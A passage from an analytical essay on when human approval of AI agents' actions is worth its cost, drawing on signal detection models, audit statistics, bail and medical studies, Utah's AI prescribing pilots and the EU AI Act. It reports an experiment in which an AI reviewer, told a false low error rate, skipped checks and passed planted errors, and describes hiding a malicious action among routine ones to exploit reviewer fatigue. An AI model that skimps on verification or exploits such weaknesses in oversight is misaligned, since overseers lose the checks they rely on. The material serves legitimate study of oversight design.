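In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average. A defect that gets through takes up 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, so L is 590 minutes and the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%.

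| Error rate p | Best checking time | Hit rate H | Work with an undetected defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |

When the AI system's error rate is above the threshold, the share of work with an undetected defect is always 0.85%. A more reliable system saves the checker time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold and checking stops. The model assumes that checkers never raise false alarms. If they instead rejected a steady 1% of good work, d′ would rise from about 2.5 to 3.7 as the hit rate rose from 58% to 92%.

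In the standing example, developer time costs $1 a minute, so L is 10,000 minutes. The next table applies Lijo's formulas to a case where 1 command in 1,000 is bad. Running every command then loses $10.00 per command, and banning them all loses $5.00.

| Average time to find a fault | Checking pays above | Best checking time | H | Expected loss per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 in 60,000 | 41 seconds | 98% | $0.85 |
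| 1 minute | 1 in 10,000 | 2 min 18 s | 90% | $3.30 |
| 5 minutes | 1 in 2,000 | 3 min 28 s | 50% | $8.47 |

If the average search takes more than about 1.9 minutes, a ban is better than even the best-timed check. False rejections would lower that threshold.

If a hurried review loses money, giving it more time may be better than removing it. If a fault takes a minute to find on average, a reviewer who looks for six seconds finds about 10% of faults, and the expected loss is $9.15 per command, much worse than with a ban. A check of 2 minutes and 18 seconds, however, would be better than the ban. The extra time helps only if what the reviewer is looking at contains evidence of the fault. A developer could study the branch deletion for an hour without learning that it affects the shared copies.

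Lijo also calculates the effect of trusting the AI too much. In the 5-minute example, a checker who believes the error rate is one tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of clock time per task, but the extra defects make the total loss 33.5 minutes greater than for a checker with the right belief. These figures assume that the true error rate is more than ten times the threshold. Overestimating the error rate tenfold increases the loss by only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to err towards distrust.

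The logarithmic formula depends on the assumed search curve, but Lijo proves that for any curve, a checker who trusts the AI too much will search for at most as long as a well-informed one and miss at least as many defects.

### An experiment with false error rates

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs containing nine financial figures taken from companies' quarterly filings. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them, such as a number from the wrong period, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the drafts. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client counted as 600 minutes, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

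When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three out of four reviews, while at 10% and above it always made all nine. The model had predicted a gradual increase. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

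Lijo then used 40 drafts, 12 of which (30%) contained errors. The reviewer caught all 12 errors when it was told the true error rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups and caught only 3 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the reviewer's instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of harm.

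A warning barely helped. In another condition, Lijo again gave the 3% rate but told the reviewing model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified but checked nothing, and 7 of the 12 errors got through.

The reviewer failed to correct the error only when it had not opened any line that exposed it. In the basic signal detection model, a mistaken base rate shifts the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged. Here it led the reviewer to collect less evidence, which lowered its sensitivity. If developers respond in the same way, a long run without accidents could make them more lenient and less able to recognise a bad command.

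The experiment used one model, which had explicit costs in its instructions and unusually clear evidence, so we can't use it to estimate how much people would cut back their checking. But it is good evidence that a stated error rate can affect how thoroughly an AI reviewer checks, so teams that use one should be careful about what they tell it.

### When people override algorithms

Studies of people working with algorithms give some idea of how often human review makes decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07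 to 0.39).

The outcome depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the combination 69%. In another experiment by the same researchers, on classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%.

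People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a weak reviewer is likely to be poor at choosing which decisions to overrule. But the experiments varied greatly, so the average result is a poor guide to any particular system.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 response to the meta-analysis, argues that people can't adapt how they work with an AI if they have no opportunity to learn. This is a reason to try giving reviewers feedback before removing them, although approval prompts provide little feedback.

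In a more recent test, people added almost nothing to a stronger AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to the language model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. Using each side's confidence to choose between their answers raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify those questions. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. Their accuracy did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong.

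Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real bail decisions in a large city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. For each judge, they compared the misconduct rate among released defendants with an estimate of the rate if the algorithm had released the same share. Comparing at the same release rate separates a judge's skill from their leniency, much as d′ measures sensitivity separately from the criterion.

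The judges' overrides raised misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants. They seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

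If this pattern holds for approval prompts, a team should find out which reviewers improve decisions before it removes them all. Pressuring the others may not help. In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. But misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits.

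Approving an agent's commands resembles these tasks in that a person can overrule a machine, and often nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. For example, a detained defendant can't miss a court date, and a rejected command can't delete a branch. Unlike a court, though, a team can run the rejected command in a sandbox and see what happens.

However, misconduct averaged about 16% in the bail study, while only 1 command in 1,000 is bad in the standing example. In that example, the weak reviewer saves money but is less accurate than running every command, and accuracy is the measure that many of the laboratory studies use.

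Participants in most laboratory experiments also lack a project owner's knowledge of what an instruction meant, so these studies probably understate what an owner can contribute. The studies are better evidence about a reviewer who sees the same text as an automated check and knows nothing more about the task. The case for removing that reviewer's approval step is fairly strong wherever the check is more accurate.

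### How many clean audits removal requires

A team that wants to stop reviewing because bad actions are rare needs evidence that they are. It can audit a random sample, examining each action carefully enough to establish whether it was bad. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no bad actions in n audits is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, of about

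3/n

100 clean audits show that the rate is probably below 3%. Lijo uses this rule to work out when checking can stop. The 0.85% threshold requires 352 clean audits, all on the same kind of task.

In Lijo's experiment, apart from the planted errors, Claude Haiku 5.5 made no mistakes in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. A full check becomes worthwhile at 4.5%, so the review could have stopped. In a separate comparison on 20 sets of filings, drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone, and the review corrected nothing.

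In the standing example, a team would need far more clean audits, about 16,000, to show that the base rate is below 1 in 5,400, the threshold at which the weak reviewer becomes worth having. A better reviewer has a lower threshold, so justifying their removal takes more audits. The strong reviewer's threshold is 1 in 74,000, which would require about 220,000. If a careful audit takes five minutes, the 16,000 audits for the weak reviewer cost about $81,000. Removing that reviewer saves at most 25 cents per command, so the team would have to run more than 300,000 commands to recover the cost.

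Requiring 95% confidence is stricter than minimising expected loss. The loss from unreviewed commands is proportional to p, so a team minimising expected loss needs only its average estimate of p to be below the threshold. If it starts by treating every rate as equally likely, its average estimate after n clean audits is 1/(n + 2), which falls below Lijo's threshold after 117 audits instead of 352. Waiting for 352 audits is still sensible when the team distrusts its starting assumptions, or when it would be slow to notice a mistake and restore review.

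The rule also assumes that the auditors find every bad action. If they find only a share A of them, the limit becomes 3/(nA). Ordinary approvals are therefore poor evidence that bad commands are rare. If the weak reviewer passes 352 commands in a row, the limit on the rate of bad commands is still about 6.3%, because that reviewer would have missed most of the bad ones.

A failure doesn't have to end the attempt, but the team must count it. One bad action in about 560 audits supports the same 0.85% limit as none in 352. If the team restarted the count after every failure, an agent with an error rate exactly at the threshold would have a 5% chance of passing each new run of 352, and with enough runs it would probably pass. Even an agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, far below Lijo's threshold, has only a 70% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error.

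### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is relaxing human review in stages for an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. Nolla Health began the one-year pilot in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total for the first two stages to about 600.

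If physicians found no errors, the first stage would show that the error rate is probably below 3%. After the second, that limit would be 0.6% with 500 patients or 0.5% with 600. Either would satisfy Lijo's 0.85% threshold, but the right threshold for acne depends on how long a physician takes to check a prescription and how much harm a wrong one does. If checking takes two minutes on average and a wrong prescription does harm worth 200 minutes of a physician's time, review is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 1%, and 300 cases without an error would be enough to show that the rate is probably below that. If the harm is worth 20,000 minutes, the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the pilot would need about 30,000 such cases.

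The pilot's limits keep the potential harm low. The AI prescribes only treatments applied to the skin and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare problems. If 1 patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction that a physician would have prevented, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such reactions among the 500.

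Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If reliable auditors had found no errors in them, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.03%. But that limit would apply to the live service only if its patients and their photographs resembled the test cases.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how hard it can be to define an error. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. They asked for more information about the rest, and a second physician reviewed those cases. At least one physician found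 the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The apparent failure rate is therefore 9% by one standard and 3% by the other, and neither would pass a test that allows no failures. Some of the 9% may reflect cautious physicians instead of bad renewals. But sending only the disputed cases to a second physician can lower the failure rate but not raise it, since nobody rechecks the renewals that the first physician wrongly approved. A fairer audit would give both physicians the same random sample of all cases, without telling either what the other had decided.

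### Audits after approval ends

Clean audits are evidence only of how the agent performed during the audits. A new model, a change to its instructions or a new kind of task can suddenly raise the error rate. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, is concerned about this in the renewal pilot, because a vendor may make significant changes to an AI system after it has been accepted without the same scrutiny.

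When a team removes the approval step, it also loses its routine source of verdicts on the agent's actions. It may notice a deleted branch quickly but never learn about a leaked access token. Random audits keep the base rate estimate up to date, whereas auditing only suspicious actions would make the agent look worse than it is. In Utah's renewal pilot, for example, physicians continue to check a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions after the initial reviews, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

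An audit after the event also avoids false rejections, because an auditor who wrongly calls a command bad doesn't stop it from running, and the team can weigh the finding before it changes any rule. If each audit takes five minutes, auditing 1 command in 100 costs five cents per command, half the price of a ten-cent approval. But the audit comes too late to prevent harm from the command it examines.

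The share of commands audited determines how much harm happens before anyone finds out. If auditors examine 1 command in 100 and recognise every bad one, about 100 bad commands will run, on average, before they find the first. The error rate doesn't change this average, because a higher rate makes both the harm and the discovery happen sooner. In the standing example, 100 bad commands cost $1 million. If auditors examine 1 command in 10, the average falls to about 10 bad commands, which cost $100,000.

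Light random auditing is enough on its own only where errors do fairly little harm or people will soon notice them anyway. A team should audit a larger share of the commands that can do serious, hidden damage. It can still estimate the overall error rate if it records each command's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It should also temporarily bring back the approval step whenever the model or its permissions change, since the earlier audits may no longer apply.

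## Assumptions that change the answer

The value formula, V = pHL − (1 − p)FB − k, assumes that every action is either good or bad, that the size of every loss is known, and that the reviewer and the base rate are fixed. It also assumes that the agent's mistakes don't mislead the reviewer, and that catching errors is the only benefit of review. Each assumption fails in some deployments, which can make review worth more or less than V, depending on the failure.

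### Actions that people label differently

*Oversight Has a Capacity* measured how far reviewers disagree about which actions are risky, using a language model to play three reviewers in place of people: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each persona sorted the same 125 coding-agent actions into safe ones, ones that need approval and ones to block. Fleiss' κ was 0.52, where 0 means raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. If everything else counts as bad, the base rate is 30% under the pragmatic persona's labels and 64% under the cautious persona's, which changes β* by a factor of four. The actions were chosen to be mostly hard cases, so everyday commands should cause less disagreement, and real people might agree more or less than the personas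 did.

Disputed labels also distort measurements of the reviewer. Suppose half the commands that a labeller calls bad are harmless and look harmless. A reviewer with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion rejects 84% of the truly bad ones and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured hit rate is 50% and the measured d′ is only 1.

Parasuraman and colleagues developed fuzzy signal detection theory for cases like this. Their example is air traffic control. Two aircraft at low altitude are officially in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller may treat 8 miles as urgent when many planes are climbing and descending, and ignore 6 miles in level flight. The theory gives each event a grade s between 0 and 1 for how far it is a signal, and each response a grade r for how far it is a "yes". One event can then be partly a hit and partly a false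 alarm:

hit = min(s, r), miss = max(s − r, 0)

false rejection = max(r − s, 0), correct approval = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

Rejecting an action of grade s counts as s of a hit and 1 − s of a false rejection. For example, if a third of labellers call a command bad and the reviewer rejects it, the rejection counts as a third of a hit and two thirds of a false rejection. H is then the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, and F is the sum of the false rejections divided by the sum of 1 − s. The value formula still holds with the average grade in place of p, provided running an action of grade s loses sL on average and rejecting it loses (1 − s)B.

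The rule for labelling commands as bad can change the answer. Suppose that, out of 10,000 commands, all labellers call the same one bad, and a third of them call each of nine others bad. The table assumes that the weak reviewer catches 13.6% of bad commands and rejects 3% of good ones under every labelling rule.

| Labelling rule | Base rate | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad only if everyone agrees | 1 in 10,000 | Run everything |
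| Graded | 1 in 2,500 | Weak review |
| Bad if anyone objects | 1 in 1,000 | Block everything |

Review is worth less, compared with running everything, under graded labels than if the team counts every disputed command as bad, and more than if it counts none of them as bad. Votes are only a rough guide to loss, because labellers could split evenly over renaming a file and also over dropping a table. A team that can estimate the expected loss from each action should use that estimate instead.

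### Reviewers who tire

Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands after many prompts, so H may depend on how much a team sends for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who can judge 25 actions before tiring. The fewest dangerous actions ran when the guard sent 64% of all actions for review. At that rate 42% of them ran, compared with 57% when the guard sent everything. This result follows from the paper's assumed fatigue curve, in which a perfect reviewer loses two percentage points of reliability with each action beyond the 25th, to a minimum of 20%.

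The formula can account for fatigue if k includes the effect of each prompt on the others. Suppose a developer reviews 100 commands a day and catches half the bad ones, and each extra prompt lowers that hit rate by 0.1 percentage points. If 1 command in 1,000 is bad, the extra prompt costs $1.00 in expected losses from additional misses (100 × 0.001 × 0.001 × $10,000), ten times the cost of the developer's time. With F at 3%, the extra command is worth reviewing only if its chance of being bad exceeds 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 20,000 without fatigue.

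Fatigue therefore lowers the value of reviewing routine commands. Removing those prompts makes the remaining reviews more valuable.

An attacker can also exploit this. In the same paper's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 routine ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%.

### Base rates that respond to review

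How often an agent proposes something bad depends partly on the people who deploy it. They decide how precisely to word its instructions and how much access to grant it, and they may be less careful if they know someone will check the result.

Suppose 1 command in 2,500 is bad without review. If review doesn't change that rate, the weak reviewer saves 29 cents per command. If developers become careless and the rate rises by 9%, the weak reviewer saves nothing. The strong reviewer, who catches 89% of bad commands and rejects 0.4% of good ones, would still save money until the rate had risen almost ninefold. But if the prospect of review makes developers more careful and halves the rate, the weak reviewer saves $2.02 per command.

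The standard model of deterrence is the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other whether to pay for a check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its use in arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance, and treats it as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the usual version. Breaking the rule is profitable when nobody checks, and checking is worth the expense when everybody breaks the rule, but checks frequent enough to stop the violations become a waste of money. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with each side's behaviour leaving the other indifferent between its two options.

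For an approval step, suppose that carelessness saves a developer $2 per command, that careless commands are always bad and careful ones always good, and that each rejection takes $50 off the developer's bonus. The weak reviewer rejects careless commands 10.6 percentage points more often than careful ones, so a review costs a careless developer $5.30 more on average than a careful one. Carelessness therefore loses the developer money when the team reviews more than 38% of commands. The team gains from reviewing only when more than 1 command in 5,400 is bad, the lower end of the weak reviewer's range. In equilibrium, 1 command in 5,400 is bad and the team reviews 38% of all commands.

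Doubling the penalty to $100 halves the share of commands the team reviews to 19% but leaves the base rate at 1 in 5,400. To lower the base rate, the team has to make review cheaper or more accurate. A reviewer who rejects at random does not deter carelessness at any penalty, because careful developers lose as much as careless ones.

At this equilibrium V is zero, even though every developer in this example would be careless without review. A team that measured its base rate and applied the formula would wrongly conclude that it could drop review without losing anything. When review deters people, calculating its value from the observed base rate gives an underestimate.

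Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same game to two language models, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. The equilibrium share of bad answers in their version of the game has the same form as the lower end of the review range, with the auditor's rewards and penalties in place of the organisation's gains and losses. Because that equilibrium isn't stable, they let the rewards change during training. In programming experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% relative to their best baselines. The effect came from training, so a person's verdicts at an approval prompt would deter an agent in this way only if its developer trained the agent on those verdicts.

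Real people don't follow the equilibrium closely. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the game in the laboratory and concluded that harsher punishment does deter, because people don't reason as far ahead as the theory requires. Ishikawa and Fontanari found a similar result in simulations of finite populations whose members copy others who do better instead of reasoning strategically. High penalties suppressed violations, as did penalties barely larger than the gain from a violation, but intermediate penalties were the least effective. In very large populations, violations and inspections rose and fell in cycles. If an approval step behaves like this, a team that measures the base rate of violations when it is low could remove review just before it rises.

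### Reviewers who share the agent's mistake

Many approval prompts show the agent's own description of what a command will do. If the agent has mistaken the team's shared branches for local copies, its description will repeat the mistake and falsely reassure the reviewer about the commands that most need checking.

Suppose a reviewer who reads only the command has a d′ of 1, and an accurate description alone would give a d′ of 1.73. If the two sources err independently, together they give a d′ of √(1² + 1.73²) = 2. But when the agent misunderstands a bad command, its description looks like that of a good command. The table uses the best criterion for d′ = 2 when 1 command in 1,000 is bad. Both reviewers reject 26% of good commands.

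| What the reviewer uses | Hit rate when the description is accurate | Hit rate when the agent misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Command and description | 91% | 44% |
| Command only | 64% | 64% |

An agent that recognises a command as harmful will usually not propose it, so misunderstandings probably account for most of the bad commands that reach a reviewer. If they account for 80%, a reviewer who uses the description catches 53% of the bad commands and saves $3.95 per command, compared with $5.00 for a ban and the $7.73 that the formula gives for a 91% hit rate. At this false rejection rate, the reviewer would do better to ignore the description if misunderstandings accounted for more than 58% of the bad commands. A test that planted bad commands with accurate descriptions would not reveal this problem, because it would measure a 91% hit rate.

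Studies of decision aids suggest that people do adopt a machine's mistakes. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. These studies concern diagnoses and predictions, so they support the direction of the effect at an approval prompt but not the size of the numbers above.

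Review is worth less when the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent, or as an automated check that has already passed the command. The best remedy is to give the reviewer evidence that doesn't come through the agent, such as a separately kept log or a dry run. A team can also measure H separately on commands that the agent has described wrongly and weight the result by how common those commands are.

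### Very large losses

In the standing example, every bad command causes a loss of $10,000. Now suppose the agent works for a payments company, and a command could erase the company's ledgers and their backups at a cost of $1 billion. About 1 in 10,000 commands is an ordinary bad command. The team thinks the rate of disasters is either 1 in 10 billion commands or 1 in 100 million. The table gives the expected loss per command if the weak reviewer is as likely to catch a disaster as an ordinary bad command.

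| Chance that the higher rate is right | Run everything | Weak review | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.60 | $1.63 | $5.00 |
| 10% | $2.09 | $2.06 | $5.00 |
| 50% | $6.05 | $5.48 | $5.00 |

The best policy changes twice as the team becomes more worried, even though the ordinary commands and the reviewer stay the same. Expected loss is proportional to the disaster rate, so only the team's average estimate of that rate matters. In the middle row, 92% of this average comes from the possibility the team considers unlikely. Auditing can't resolve the uncertainty, because the team would need about 3 billion clean audits to show that the rate was below 1 in 1 billion.

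The best option is even less stable if there is no largest loss. Suppose losses of $10,000 come from 1 command in 10,000, and each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as common. Each size of loss then adds $1.00 to the expected loss per command. If the team counts only losses of $10,000, it should run everything. If it counts losses up to $10 million, the weak review is best, and if it counts losses up to $1 billion, a ban is best. With no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite for any reviewer who ever misses one of these commands, so a ban is always best under the formula.

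When the possible loss is very large, review always looks better than running everything, but blocking the command looks better still. In the payments example, the weak reviewer is worth having only if the disaster rate is between about 1 in 1.2 billion and 1 in 220 million. A possible catastrophe may therefore be a better argument for blocking the command than for adding an approval prompt.

The most useful fix is to limit the loss, with backups that the agent can't reach, spending limits and narrow permissions. The decision then depends again on quantities that a team can estimate. Where a large loss remains possible, the team can work out the rates at which its decision would change and ask whether anyone has good reason to think the true rate is above or below them. If the loss could bankrupt the company, expected value is also too lenient, because it treats one loss of $1 billion as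 no worse than 100,000 losses of $10,000.

### Accountability, correction and legal duty

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, describe benefits of human oversight that V leaves out. The law can hold a person responsible for a decision but not an AI system, which has no legal personhood. A person can also respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. In their example, a teacher learns that an underperforming student has a learning disability or difficulties at home and offers extra time or a different form of assessment. Empathy matters much more in decisions about people than in approving shell commands, but accountability matters in both.

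Review can also help a team correct the agent. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which uses patterns across many outputs to redesign or retrain the system. If each catch in the standing example led to a fix that prevented two further bad commands, a catch would be worth $30,000 instead of $10,000, and the weak reviewer would be worth having if more than 1 command in 16,300 were bad, instead of 1 in 5,400. The gain is smaller if the team would have fixed the fault anyway after the first accident, or if random audits would have revealed it.

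If the law forbids using a system without human review, the team has to compare review with not using the system, instead of with running every command unreviewed. At 1 bad command in 10,000, the weak review loses $1.11 per command and not using the system loses $5.00, so the team should keep a reviewer it would otherwise remove.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act creates a duty of this general kind for high-risk AI systems, although it doesn't require a person to approve every action. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The rule closest to an approval step covers remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.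 Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its high-risk rules, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the published text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline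 last updated that month.

Green argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. After surveying 41 policies on such oversight, Green concludes that people can't reliably do what the policies require, and that the requirement makes flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the score. Green argues that if the court would not have allowed the score without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

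The standing example shows how large this effect could be. At 1 bad command in 1,000, a team with no reviewer should ban the commands and lose $5.00 per command. If it instead allows them because it has the weak reviewer, it loses $8.89 per command. The reviewer still catches some bad commands, but the approval step leaves the team worse off because people overestimated how well it worked.

Green also objects that mandated oversight shifts blame from the leaders and vendors who chose a system to the people who operate it. That weakens the argument from accountability. A developer who approves the branch deletion can be held accountable for it only if the prompt gave some sign that the branches were shared. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

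Most of Green's evidence comes from algorithms that score people for courts, police and welfare agencies. Reviewers of agents' actions have shown some ability to tell bad actions from good ones, and showing them better evidence on the screen seems to improve it, so the finding that oversight fails may not fully apply to them. Even if these reviewers are useful, the objection to mandates holds if lawmakers and managers overestimate them, which is easy when nobody has measured H. Article 14 requires effective oversight, but Corrêa and colleagues find that the Act doesn't specify how organisations should arrange it or how long it should last. Green would require a government agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it uses an algorithm. For an approval step, the agency's evidence would have to include H and F, measured on the kinds of action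 the agent proposes.
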